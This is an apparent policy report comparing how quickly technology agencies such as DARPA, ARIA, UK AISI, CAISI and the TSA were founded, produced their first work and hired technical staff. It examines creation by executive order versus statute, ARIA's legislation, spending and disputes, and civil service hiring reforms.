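# How Fast New Technology Agencies Act, and What This Means for AI Oversight

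## The agencies compared and four ways to measure their speed

Governments often respond to a new technology by creating a public body to deal with it. The United States did this for space and missile research in 1958, and Britain and the United States both did it for artificial intelligence (AI) in the autumn of 2023. Some agencies have a team and a first project within months of the decision to create them, while others take a couple of years to open. Possible explanations for the difference include the legal act that creates the agency, its hiring and purchasing rules, who inside it can approve decisions, and how firmly politicians support it.

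Agency speed has become an urgent matter for AI because the technology changes quickly and the bodies that oversee it are young. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute, expressed concern about "the relative speed of the technology compared to the institutions like governments" in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In November, the institute's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), raised the same concern with the prime minister in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. Burnham then told a parliamentary committee that the directors were highly uncertain but believed that, on the present course, AI could outpace people's ability to control it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

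Most of the evidence on what makes new technology agencies fast or slow comes from nine of them. Six are American, two are British and one belongs to the European Union. They do different work, which affects how comparable they are.

### Funders, buyers, evaluators and regulators

A funder pays others to do research. The best-known example is the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a military agency that pays companies and universities to attempt technically risky projects. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) also funds high-risk research, and ministers gave it £800 million to spend up to 2025/26.

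A buyer purchases products for the government to use. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) helps the US armed forces buy technology from commercial companies, including ones that have never sold to the military. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) was the Pentagon's office for bringing AI into military use, until the Pentagon merged it with other offices to form the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). In-Q-Tel falls between a funder and a buyer. It is a non-profit company, legally outside the government, that the CIA helped set up to invest in start-ups with products useful to intelligence agencies.

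An evaluator tests things and reports the results. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The British government founded it as the AI Safety Institute. Its American counterpart, CAISI, is a testing center in the Commerce Department. CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

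A regulator issues binding rules. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) mostly helps US civilian agencies and infrastructure companies defend their computer systems, but it can also give federal civilian agencies binding security orders, so it is partly a regulator.

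UK AISI is a small funder as well as an evaluator, having awarded more than £15 million in research grants by its own account. It has no power to compel developers to cooperate. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, then technology secretary Donelan (2023) stated that the institute "is not a regulator itself". Another minister, Narayan (2025), confirmed in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, that it tests models in voluntary collaboration with developers. An evaluator in this position can work only as fast as developers give it access.

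An agency that awards grants faster than another makes binding rules is not necessarily better run. A grant goes to an applicant, and if the project fails, the government loses some money and the official in charge can stop paying. A rule applies to people who did not ask for it, may badly want to avoid it, and can usually challenge it in court. Regulators therefore spend part of their time hearing from the affected parties, and an agency that skipped this step might lose the rule in court. A rule can also reach a whole industry, while a grant reaches one laboratory. Comparisons are much safer between agencies of the same kind, or between an agency's early years and its later ones.

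### Ordinary procedures that take time

Four routines slow almost any public body. Under competitive hiring, it must advertise a post and assess the eligible applicants against common criteria before it makes an offer. Under procurement rules, it must publish what it wants, invite bids and be ready to justify its choice to the losing bidders. Its legislature grants money a year at a time, so a project thought of in spring may have to wait for the next annual budget. Under notice and comment, the US form of rulemaking, an agency must publish a draft rule, take comments from the public and answer them before the rule binds anyone.

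A new agency faces all of this at once, with no established routines. The IBM Center for The Business of Government (2016) and the National Academy of Public Administration brought together people who had set up new federal agencies. Much of their advice was mundane, such as making sure staff knew on the first day who was in charge and how to buy paper. They recommended hiring an experienced procurement executive, borrowing functions from central service agencies instead of building everything, and setting goals for day one, day 90 and the end of the first year. They also warned that special hiring flexibilities are usually temporary. These are practitioners' unattributed recollections and include no measurements, but they suggest that an agency could start quickly and then slow down when those flexibilities expire, regardless of its leaders or mission.

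### What "fast" can mean

People who call an agency fast may be thinking of quite different things, and four measures separate them.

*Founding delay* is the time from the public decision to create an agency to the day it legally exists with a head and working staff. ARIA's was long. Times Higher Education's *Meet Aria* (2021) reported the government's plan on 19 February 2021, almost two years before the agency legally existed. *Legal establishment of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)* (Shapps, 2023), a minister's letter to a parliamentary committee, gave 25 January 2023 as the date the agency would come into being, and the UK government's *Research agency supporting high risk, high reward research formally established* confirmed that it had. ARIA already had a chief executive and a chair by then.

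UK AISI's founding delay looks very short by comparison. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced the institute on 26 October 2023, and the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* marked its launch seven days later, on 2 November. Seven days understates the delay, though, because the institute took over an existing team, the Frontier AI Taskforce. Ian Hogarth, who chaired both, recalled in the AI Security Institute's fourth progress report that the technology department had a single AI researcher when he arrived in June 2023. Counting from June, the delay is closer to five months, which is still short.

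*First output* is the time from legal existence to the first real product, such as a contract, a grant, a test result or a rule. UK AISI's first published test results, in the AI Security Institute's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, covered five language models that the public was already using. The institute gave only partial results and identified the models by color names instead of their real names. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) dates the results to 20 May 2024, six and a half months after the launch, compared with a founding delay of one week.

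Even this depends on what one counts. In his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) announced on 5 February 2024 that the institute had begun pre-deployment testing, which means testing models before their developers release them. He also noted that taskforce demonstrations had opened the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park the previous November, before the institute formally existed. Publication seems the fairer marker for an evaluator because outsiders cannot judge the work before then, but a minister who had already seen private results might reasonably disagree.

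Inherited work also explains some of DARPA's early pace. Defense secretary Neil McElroy created the agency, first named ARPA, by directive on 7 February 1958. DARPA's *ARPA is born* lists its first research areas as space technology, missile defense and solid propellants. By August, six months later, ARPA had approved a proposal for a large heavy-lift rocket, according to DARPA's sixtieth-anniversary publication. The proposal came from Wernher von Braun's team, which was already working in an Army missile agency, and ARPA suggested powering the rocket with a cluster of available engines.

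*Cycle time* is the time an agency takes to complete one ordinary unit of its work once it is running. The time to first output predicts it poorly, as CAISI shows. The Commerce Department announced the center on 1 November 2023, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) dates its first testing agreements, with the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI, to 29 August 2024, about ten months later. But NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes a joint test with UK AISI of a model that Anthropic released on 22 October 2024, less than eight weeks after the agreements.

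UK AISI tested more than 30 models between November 2023 and October 2025, or more than one a month, according to Narayan's written answer. This is the closest figure to a cycle time for the agency, but it measures output. Several teams can test several models at once, so a single test may take much more or much less than a month.

*Lasting speed* asks whether an agency is still fast five or more years after its founding. ARIA reaches that age in January 2028 and the two AI testing bodies in late 2028, so it is too early to know whether their early pace will hold. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that CAISI had no permanent director in November 2026 and had stopped publishing its research, which are already reasons to doubt that its pace will hold.

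The table gives a date only where a document or news report named above fixes it.

| Agency | Kind | Announced | Legally in being | First output | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | Funder | | 7 February 1958 | Approval of a heavy-lift rocket, by August 1958 | Operating |
| In-Q-Tel | Funder and buyer | | | | |
| DIU | Buyer | | | | |
| JAIC, later CDAO | Buyer | | | | JAIC merged into the CDAO |
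| CISA | Regulator in part | | | | |
| ARIA | Funder | By 19 February 2021 | 25 January 2023 | | Operating |
| UK AISI | Evaluator | 26 October 2023 | 2 November 2023 | Test results on five models, 20 May 2024 | Operating, with over 100 technical staff |
| CAISI | Evaluator | 1 November 2023 | | Testing agreements with two developers, 29 August 2024 | Operating, with no permanent director |
| EU AI Office | Regulator | | | | |

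CAISI lacks a legal founding date. The notice naming its first director, US Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, describes the institute in one sentence as something that "will be established" and in another as something that "was established". An office inside an existing department can form gradually, with no single day on which it starts to exist. UK AISI's date is also somewhat imprecise, because the institute is part of a ministry and 2 November 2023 is the day ministers launched it. ARIA has a clearer legal date because Parliament created it by statute.

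### How far the comparison can be trusted

The comparison covers only nine agencies, and there are about as many possible explanations for their speed. This makes it easy to find a feature that the fast agencies share but hard to show that the feature made them fast. The agencies' different tasks make it harder still, since a funder may seem fast next to a regulator for reasons unrelated to its design.

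Surviving records also favor successful agencies. DARPA's *The Sputnik surprise* describes how ARPA began a weather satellite program in 1958, handed it to the civilian space agency NASA in 1959, and so produced the prototype for today's weather satellites. An agency that closed quietly after three years leaves no such account, and much of what is known about UK AISI's first year comes from progress reports by its own chair. This makes it harder to know what to copy from a successful agency. For example, testing whether DARPA owes its speed to the freedom it gives individual officials would require finding agencies that gave the same freedom and were still slow, but those agencies left the fewest records. CAISI presents a milder version of the problem. Now that it has stopped publishing, outsiders cannot tell whether it tests models more slowly than before or only in private.

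The most serious difficulty is probably that some agencies were founded in response to a crisis. ARPA was created four months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite (Defense Media Network, *DARPA's 60-Year Space Adventure*). British ministers also invoked Sputnik when they set up their AI institute, calling the release of the chatbot ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in the foreword to DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). A frightened government will find money and waive objections for almost any design, so a quick founding may reflect the government's alarm more than anything about the agency. ARIA was founded without a comparable shock and took 23 months, but it also had to wait for an act of Parliament, so this single case cannot show how much each factor mattered.

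Comparing agencies created in response to the same alarm partly solves this problem. The British and American governments announced their AI testing institutes within a week of each other, around the same summit, to do much the same job on models from some of the same companies. The alarm that prompted them therefore cannot explain why they later diverged. By 2026 the British institute had £66 million a year. The American one had $10 million, which ABC News put at about an eighth of the British budget, and had lost two directors since April. Money and political backing are the obvious explanations, though the institutes also sit in different kinds of departments and have been through different changes of government.

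## Creating an agency by executive order or by statute

Britain launched UK AISI in one week but took 23 months to establish ARIA in law. Part of the gap arose because ministers could set up UK AISI inside a government department on their own authority, while ARIA required legislation. The choice of route also determines what an agency may do and how easily a later government can close it.

### Creation by order

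A minister can create a unit quickly, without a new law, by putting the decision in writing. In the United States, a department head can do the same, or the president can sign an executive order, a formal instruction to the executive branch. The department's lawyers find an existing power that covers the work, its finance staff move money from an existing budget, and other offices lend people until the unit can hire its own. The unit can start within weeks because it uses the department's payroll, offices and contracts. A defense secretary's directive created ARPA this way in 1958.

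A unit created by executive order has only the powers its department already had. Only the legislature can exempt it from procurement or civil service law. The order also cannot force a private company to hand over anything the department could not already demand under existing law. The next minister can abolish the unit with a signature. Since 1944, US law has also barred an agency created by presidential order from spending money for more than a year without Congress's approval, which probably helps explain why presidents tend to place new bodies inside existing departments.

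British ministers could have created a research funder without a new statute. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022) list the Science and Technology Act 1965, which let the minister fund research by others, among the laws already in force. But ministers wanted an agency at a distance from themselves and exempt from rules that other public funders follow, which required an act of Parliament.

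### ARIA's two years of waiting

The government promised a new way of funding high-risk research in December 2019 and committed £800 million to it in July 2020. Ministers set out their plan in February 2021, and the bill entered the House of Commons on 2 March.

A British bill goes through much the same stages in each house: a general debate, line-by-line examination in committee, and a final round of amendments and votes. The two houses then settle their differences, and the bill becomes law when it receives Royal Assent. The Commons finished with the ARIA bill on 7 June 2021. The House of Lords received it the next day but did not hold its general debate until 2 November. The bill received Royal Assent on 24 February 2022. MPs and peers debated it on about a dozen days in that year, so it spent most of the time waiting for a place in the timetable.

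The clause that establishes ARIA did not take effect until 25 January 2023, after the act had received Royal Assent, according to UK Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* (2022). In the meantime, ministers had to find someone to run the agency. Their first choice, DARPA's deputy director Peter Highnam, withdrew before he started, and in July 2022 they named Ilan Gur, who had helped start ARPA-E, DARPA's sister agency for energy.

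| Stage | Date | Months since the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers announce the plan | February 2021 | 0 |
| Bill enters the Commons | March 2021 | 1 |
| Royal Assent | February 2022 | 12 |
| Ministers name the chief executive and chair | July 2022 | 17 |
| ARIA legally exists | January 2023 | 23 |
| First program directors start | October 2023 | 32 |
| First small "seed" projects begin | May 2024 | 39 |
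| First projects in a full program begin | July 2024 | 41 |

The need for a statute explains only part of the 705 days between the agency's announcement and its legal existence. Parliament took 359 days to pass the bill. Another 335 days, roughly half the total, then went on recruiting leaders and preparing to open, and some of that work could have overlapped with the debates.

ARIA also needed time to become a working agency after it legally existed. A unit inside a ministry can use the ministry's administrative systems, but ARIA had to acquire its own. According to ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2023/24* (2024), it chose an IT provider in January 2023 and a procurement system in August, and had a finance system running in February 2024, just over a year after it opened. In February 2023, ARIA advertised for program directors, its name for program managers, the officials who personally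 choose, fund and stop research projects. The first eight started in October. ARIA's first output, the seed projects, came about 16 months after it legally existed.

### What the Act gave ARIA

ARIA is a corporation separate from the Crown. It can make grants and loans, buy shares in companies, award prizes and carry out research itself. The chair appoints its executives, and the minister can refuse consent only on grounds of national security.

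Section 3 of the Act lets ARIA give particular weight to the large benefits that research with a high risk of failure might bring. British public bodies answer to auditors and Parliament for wasted money, and an official who has funded nine failures for one success can cite section 3 in defence.

One paragraph in a schedule to the Act exempts ARIA from procurement rules. The regulations on public contracts bind every "contracting authority", and the paragraph changes the definition of that term to exclude ARIA. ARIA can therefore commission work from a company without the advertised competition that a ministry would have to run. It often holds competitions for its funding anyway, as it did when it chose its "activation partners", the outside organizations that help turn its research into businesses.

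ARIA is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act 2000 because the Act applies to bodies on a list, and Parliament never added ARIA to it. The drafters then had to write several clauses so that tax, data protection and other laws would treat ARIA as if it were on the list. The national auditor still checks ARIA's accounts, the Parliamentary Ombudsman can investigate it, and it must report to Parliament every year.

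The Act protects ARIA from dissolution for ten years after its passing, until February 2032. After that, a minister can close ARIA by regulations, but must consult it first and win a vote in both houses. A future Parliament could repeal the Act sooner. The Act also guarantees no money, which is a bigger gap in the protection. The £800 million came from ministers' spending plans, and the Act only allows the minister to make grants and attach conditions to them. A hostile government could therefore cut almost all of ARIA's funding without dissolving it.

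Three departments in turn have sponsored the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) since Parliament passed the Act that created it, and the governing party changed in 2024. ARIA kept its legal form and exemptions throughout, and the government increased its funding in 2025. A unit that existed only by ministerial decision would have been easier to merge or rename at each of those changes.

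### Spending, staff and pace

ARIA spent £7.9 million in the year to March 2024 and £30.7 million in the year after, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2024–25* (2025). It spent £152.3 million in the year to March 2026, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026). The three-year total of about £191 million is less than a quarter of the £800 million that ministers had set aside. ARIA attributes the shortfall to its late start. Its commitments are much larger than its spending because projects run for several years. At the end of March 2026 it had active research agreements worth £514.1 million, and it supports more than 200 teams.

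ARIA has few staff, with 37 in March 2024, 53 a year later and 86 in March 2026. In the latest year it spent £128.5 million on research and £10.4 million on staff, although it also pays outside firms to handle much of its administration.

ARIA spent nearly £32 million less than the £183.9 million Parliament had authorized for 2025–26. ARIA says it does not try to spend its full allowance, because program directors move or cut funding as results come in. Slowness in signing contracts could also explain the underspend. In January 2026, ARIA forecast spending of about £150 million, close to the final figure, so the underspend did not surprise its managers.

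It is unclear whether ARIA is getting faster. The first program directors took nine months from their first day to fund the first projects in a full program. The second group joined in April 2025, and ARIA expected spending on their programs to begin in 2026, which is no quicker. ARIA had wanted six programs under way by December 2024 but had three by the following March, after what it called early lessons from its tendering process. It still signed £219 million of program agreements that year, above its target of £208 million. In 2025–26 it approved eight new programs, for a total of 15, but the value of new agreements fell from £295 million to £221 million.

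ARIA's best evidence of speed is a single project, in which a team building equipment to observe the Arctic went from concept to a field-ready battery in three months with help from one of the activation partners. The agency estimates that the same work could have taken up to four years under traditional funding, but nobody ran a traditionally funded version for comparison.

### Objections to secrecy and to the choice of projects

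Before ARIA existed, a briefing for the House of Lords noted that MPs generally welcomed the agency but questioned its accountability, particularly its exemption from freedom of information law. One peer warned that the exemption would "engender mistrust", according to Research Professional News (2021), while the government argued that information requests were the wrong form of scrutiny for a body with so few staff. openDemocracy's *Revealed* (2022) reports that the government released the internal discussions that led to this view only after the information rights watchdog ruled against it.

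Ministers have kept to the same defense. In a Lords debate (Hansard, *ARIA*, 2025), a minister ruled out bringing ARIA under the law and described it as a deliberately small body whose staff should focus mostly on research. According to Hansard, the government also replied that ARIA publishes quarterly disclosures and follows separate rules on environmental information.

ARIA's small size is a weak reason to exempt it from freedom of information law, which covers even parish councils with one part-time clerk. That reason has grown weaker as ARIA has added staff and signed half a billion pounds of agreements. The exemption also did not spare ARIA the work of handling requests. When journalists asked for spending details under the environmental information rules, ARIA argued that the information was not environmental and lost, according to Prospect's *The weekly constitutional*. Secrecy could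 plausibly let program directors back odd ideas without fear of bad press, but no one has shown that it made ARIA faster.

The sharpest dispute over ARIA's choice of projects concerns solar geoengineering, or cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight away. ARIA is funding research that includes small outdoor experiments. *ARIA* (2026), by ETC Group, a campaign group critical of new technologies, accuses the agency of breaching international moratoria, chiefly one that governments agreed under the UN biodiversity convention in 2010. That moratorium is not legally binding and exempts small studies in a controlled setting, so the accusation depends largely on whether an outdoor test can count as controlled. ETC Group also objects to the size of the programme, which it says leading climate scientists called by far the largest commitment any government had made to such research.

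Ministers have answered by pointing to ARIA's independence. In *Advanced Research and Invention Agency*, a written answer to Parliament, Clark (2025) said that ARIA is free to choose its own projects and that the government supports its work in this area. A year later, under the same title, Narayan (2026) called the research cautious and controlled. A scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre added that the program also covers modeling and governance, and that any field test must first pass an environmental impact assessment and a public consultation. ARIA lists environmental damage among the risks it will not take to any significant degree, and its ethics committee reviews its programs. An agency designed to let individuals make bold choices will sometimes make unpopular ones, and these safeguards, though reasonable, do not fully answer critics who object that so few people could commit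 the country to the research at all.

ARIA's new chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, faced two further complaints at a Lords hearing in September 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026). A former science minister feared that ARIA's mostly American activation partners would take its best discoveries abroad. Fisher replied that they must set up British operations and invest all the money in Britain. She admitted that "we are not where we want to be" on the concentration of funding around London, Oxford and Cambridge. ARIA's accounts show that London, the East of England and the South East received about 66% of new funding by value in 2024–25 and about 68% in 2025–26.

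ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, had resigned two days before the hearing, after taking a senior role at Anthropic. McDonald (2026), the science minister, wrote to a Commons committee that officials had learned of his plan to take the role on 31 July and agreed safeguards in August. Clifford was to stay until 6 November, and ARIA and Anthropic could not form new partnerships in the meantime. Such conflicts matter more in a body like ARIA than in a ministry, because the Act lets its chair appoint executives and gives the minister little say over them.

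### A deadline written into law

Legislatures can also set an agency's pace by statute. After the hijackings of 11 September 2001, the US Congress took ten weeks to pass the Aviation and Transportation Security Act, which President George W. Bush signed on 19 November. In a crisis, a legislature can evidently act almost as quickly as a minister. The act created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and gave it one year to replace private contractors' staff with federal employees at the checkpoints of every commercial airport except five, which kept private screeners as an experiment.

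The TSA met the deadline. It took over the airlines' screening contracts in February 2002, sent its first federal screeners to Baltimore's airport at the end of April, and had the rest in place by 19 November. By then it had hired more than 40,000 passenger screeners, and by early 2003 more than 55,000 screeners in all, including those who checked baggage. Congress had helped by exempting screeners from ordinary civil service rules and letting the agency use the Federal Aviation Administration's looser purchasing system.

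The TSA hired a testing company, NCS Pearson, to recruit and assess applicants under a contract initially worth about $104 million. The final cost was about $740 million, or roughly $13,000 per screener hired. The Washington Post reported in 2005 that federal auditors had questioned roughly $300 million of it. During the contract, the agency moved the assessments from Pearson's existing test centers to temporary sites in hotels, and it had few staff of its own to oversee the contractor. Pearson attributed the growth in cost to the agency's changes.

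The TSA's background checks also fell behind its hiring, and in 2003 it dismissed more than a thousand screeners, many after their checks were finally done. The deadline to screen all checked baggage for explosives by the end of 2002 proved too tight, and Congress gave some airports another year. The staffing deadline was easier to meet because anyone could see whether a federal employee stood at a checkpoint, while careful vetting slipped because it was harder to see from outside.

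"Deadlines in Administrative Law" (2008), by the law professors Jacob Gersen and Anne Joseph O'Connell, gives better evidence of what deadlines usually do than a single emergency can. It uses the Unified Agenda, the government's regular public list of rules in progress, to compare US federal rules with and without statutory deadlines. Rules with deadlines tended to be finished modestly faster. Agencies under a deadline were also more likely to skip notice and comment, so part of the time saved came from reducing public consultation.

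Gersen and O'Connell also pointed out that a deadline for one rule can delay others. An agency with a fixed staff has to take people off other rules to hurry one, so a deadline may change the order of work more than the total amount. Outsiders can sue an agency that misses a statutory deadline, which gives them some control over its priorities. Comparing rules with and without deadlines probably overstates the effect of deadlines a little, since Congress tends to set them for rules it cares about, and agencies might have hurried those anyway. Agencies also often miss statutory deadlines, as CISA did in October 2025 with its final rule on reporting cyberattacks.

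The TSA had generous funding, relaxed hiring rules and national attention, which most agencies under a deadline lack. A legislature that sets only a deadline should expect a smaller effect.

### Starting by order and legislating later

An executive order lets an agency start early but gives it little else. The agency can work only where existing law allows or companies cooperate, and whoever runs the department can close it. A statute can give it exemptions, binding powers and some protection from closure, but may take a year or more to pass unless there is an emergency. That wait delays some research if the agency is a funder, but if it has to oversee a fast-moving technology, the technology could change before the agency opens.

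Governments can avoid much of this by starting an agency through executive action and passing a statute later. Congress authorized the Pentagon's advanced research projects five days after the 1958 directive that created ARPA. DIU ran for eight years on a defense secretary's authority before Congress wrote it into law in 2023. In 2018, Congress turned an existing branch of the Department of Homeland Security into CISA.

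ARIA could have started the same way. The minister already had the power to fund research, and the Act provides for moving staff and property to ARIA from the department or from UK Research and Innovation, the country's main research funder. A small team could have begun work in 2021 under ordinary rules, chosen the first program directors and moved to ARIA when the law took effect. The argument against this is that the first year shapes an organization. People hired under civil service terms, working with a ministry's lawyers and forms, might have carried those habits with them, and ARIA's chair believed that the agency's success depended on the people it attracted at the start. This worry is serious for an agency meant to behave unlike a ministry, but less so for a testing body, which needs access and technical skill more than an unusual culture.

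The bigger risk of creating an agency by executive order is that a statute never follows. Once a unit is running and its minister can announce results, a bill to strengthen it has to compete with the government's other legislation, and the companies it deals with may prefer it without powers. UK AISI is still part of a ministry three years after its launch. In the United States, supporters of CAISI have proposed bills to write it into law, but it went its first three years without its own statute, and the government renamed it during that time.

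## Hiring technical staff

An agency created by a minister's order or a statute still has to hire its staff. ARIA had legally existed for about nine months when its first program directors started work, even though it did not have to follow civil service hiring rules. A testing body inside a government department has to follow those rules while competing with AI companies for some of the world's most sought-after specialists.

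### An ordinary US federal hire

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's central human resources agency, decides who is eligible for competitive federal jobs and how agencies must advertise them. Agencies add their own practices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service*.

A manager who wants to hire someone must first get the position approved and funded. The manager and the human resources (HR) staff then write a position description, which determines the grade and therefore the pay. HR advertises the job, screens the applicants, gives preference to eligible military veterans and sends the manager a list of qualified candidates. The manager interviews people from the list and picks one, or starts again if nobody is suitable. HR makes the chosen candidate a tentative offer. The candidate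 gets a final offer and a start date only after a background check.

Federal hiring took 101 days on average in fiscal year 2024, MeriTalk reported from OPM's data. The average had risen by about four days since 2021, according to FedManager's *Dashboard Gives Insight into Federal Government Hiring Timelines*. OPM's *Time-to-Hire data* measure the calendar days from when a manager's request enters the system to the new employee's first day. The average excludes any time spent before the request, and presumably also searches that end with nobody hired.

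The Federation of American Scientists (2024) split the 101 days into 55 from the request to the accepted offer and 46 from acceptance to the first day. Part of the 46 days is the notice people give their old employers, which no reform can remove, and the rest is mostly vetting and paperwork.

Jobs that involve classified information take even longer to fill, because the recruit needs a security clearance. Investigators check years of addresses, jobs, finances and foreign contacts, and a Top Secret clearance commonly takes more than half a year. Agencies can sometimes let people start on an interim clearance or on unclassified work, but that helps less when the job is to test whether an AI model could help someone build a weapon. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Reforming Federal Hiring for Tech Policy Talent* (2025) estimates that critical technical roles usually take six to nine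 months to fill, though the foundation is a think tank proposing its own reforms.

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to hire in under 80 days. OPM planned to achieve this by streamlining background checks and letting agencies share lists of candidates they had already assessed, according to its *Merit Hiring Fact Sheet* (2025). In August 2026 OPM also pressed agencies to use AI in hiring, according to Robles's *OPM memo pushes agencies to speed up hiring with AI* (2026). AI can probably sort applications faster, but it does less to shorten the 46 days after acceptance. Federal News Network's outside commentary *Federal hiring reform will stall at the HR-Personnel Security handoff* (2026) similarly argues that agencies need a single process that runs from planning the post to the new hire's first day.

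Agencies report their own hiring times, so the figures deserve some caution. *Time to Hire* (2026), by the inspector general of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, found that GAO's hires in key occupations had taken about 103 days in fiscal 2024. GAO's internal calculations had left out about 30% of those hires and used inaccurate start dates. Since even GAO, which audits other agencies, made these errors, other agencies' figures may not be much more accurate.

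### Class approvals at UK AISI

AI companies hire much faster. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* reports that specialists in frontier AI normally expect to go from application to onboarding in one week. The Commission, which regulates recruitment to the British civil service, gives no data to support this, and one week is probably the fast end of the range. But even if another employer took a month, the candidate would start work there before the average US agency had an accepted offer.

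British law requires departments to appoint civil servants on merit after fair and open competition. Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 lets the Civil Service Commission exempt an appointment from this requirement if the needs of the civil service justify it. The Commission has used this power to create ten standing exceptions, such as temporary appointments and secondments, in which an outside employer lends someone to the government. Departments can usually make a temporary appointment of up to two years without the Commission's approval.

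UK AISI ran into a limit on pay. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions*, a department needs approval before appointing anyone by exception at director level, or at a lower grade if the salary reaches director level. An AI engineer who manages nobody can earn that much. A separate business case for each such engineer would have delayed the hire while the candidate was weighing other offers.

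In 2024 the institute took the problem to the Commission, and together they piloted "class approvals", in which the Commission clears a set number of appointments to a defined type of role before the department knows whom it will appoint. The institute's parent department had to show that the team needed to start quickly to meet an urgent goal, and that nobody elsewhere in government had the skills. The conditions covered the type of role and the institute's assessment process, which had to include several technical and behavioral interviews. The department also had to report regularly on each appointee.

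The pilot covered only a small number of people. Once the institute had shown that it kept to the conditions, the Commission expanded the pilot and raised the department's allowance. It has not said by how much, but the Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 senior-paid appointments at UK AISI that the department reported between April and October 2025. They ranged from research engineers to the heads of testing and alignment, and all were temporary, for 24 months.

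The method has spread. The Civil Service Commission (2025) issued ten class approvals in the year to March 2025, including one that let the Ministry of Defence bring in Australian staff for up to five years to learn how to build and run nuclear-powered submarines. By late 2025 the education and foreign ministries and the competition regulator were also bringing in people under class approvals or similar group approvals. UK AISI was the only body on the 2025 list using this route to put people directly on its own payroll, as the 18 appointments elsewhere were all secondments.

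A class approval removes only one of the delays in hiring. UK AISI's *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, a 2026 job advertisement, lists a screening interview, a take-home test, a technical interview, a behavioral interview and a conversation with senior leaders. The successful candidate must then pass security vetting. The Commission's account doesn't include how long the institute itself takes to hire, but these steps seem unlikely to fit into a week.

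Vetting also limits whom the agencies can hire. UK AISI's *Careers* page says the institute can hire almost any nationality for technical roles and will sponsor visas, but the highest level of clearance usually requires ten or more years of living in Britain. Recent arrivals can therefore take many of the jobs but usually not the most sensitive ones. CAISI employs only US citizens, and none of the six teams on its careers page was hiring at the end of September 2026.

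### Pay, and what recruits gave up

The Star reported in 2026 that UK AISI pays its staff up to £145,000 a year, with exceptions for senior leaders. Many had turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who leads the team that tries to break through models' safeguards, came to London from Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, sold his early stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion.

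Paying even £145,000 requires a special allowance within the civil service pay system. At the top of the scale in the 2026 advertisement, the base salary is £74,605 and a "technical allowance" adds £70,395. The employer's pension contribution of about 29% applies only to the base, so the total package is less generous than one with a base salary of £145,000.

The institute also offers non-financial benefits, including access to unreleased models from several companies and a direct line to the prime minister's office. These evidently persuade some excellent people to join, but the accounts come from those who accepted, and nobody has counted the candidates who were put off by the salary. In mid-2026 UK AISI advertised a job paying £44,620 to work on pay and retention, which it called top priorities for its director and chief technical officer.

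The two-year terms add to the retention problem. The appointments made in April 2025 end in April 2027. To keep those people, the department must either get the Commission's approval to extend their terms or make them permanent through a process the Commission accepts as fair and merit-based. An agency that hires quickly on two-year terms has to repeat much of the effort when they end, just as its staff have enough experience to earn more elsewhere.

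### DARPA's hiring power

The best-known American exception is DARPA's. In 1998 Congress gave the agency an experimental power to hire eminent scientists and engineers from outside government without following the ordinary appointment rules. The director could pay them more than the normal scale allowed and hire them for up to four years, with an extension of up to two. Congress capped the number of posts. It later made the power permanent, let the director pay a handful of people more than a cabinet secretary earns, and extended versions of the power to other defense bodies.

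DARPA can also borrow people. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, a professor can work at a federal agency for two years, and usually two more if both sides agree, while remaining an employee of the university. The agency reimburses some or all of the salary. Like a British secondment, this keeps the person off the civil service pay scale.

Both tools suit an agency that wants a particular expert for a particular problem and does not expect to keep that person. They cannot explain DARPA's early speed, because the hiring power came forty years after the agency was founded. They probably did more to keep the agency fast later, because they let it continue recruiting from industry and universities long after the alarm over Sputnik had faded.

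Agencies across the government can use a weaker tool, direct-hire authority, which OPM can grant where there is a severe shortage of candidates or a critical hiring need. It lets an agency hire without ranking applicants or applying veterans' preference, but it does not change pay or vetting.

### Seven years to build a hiring system

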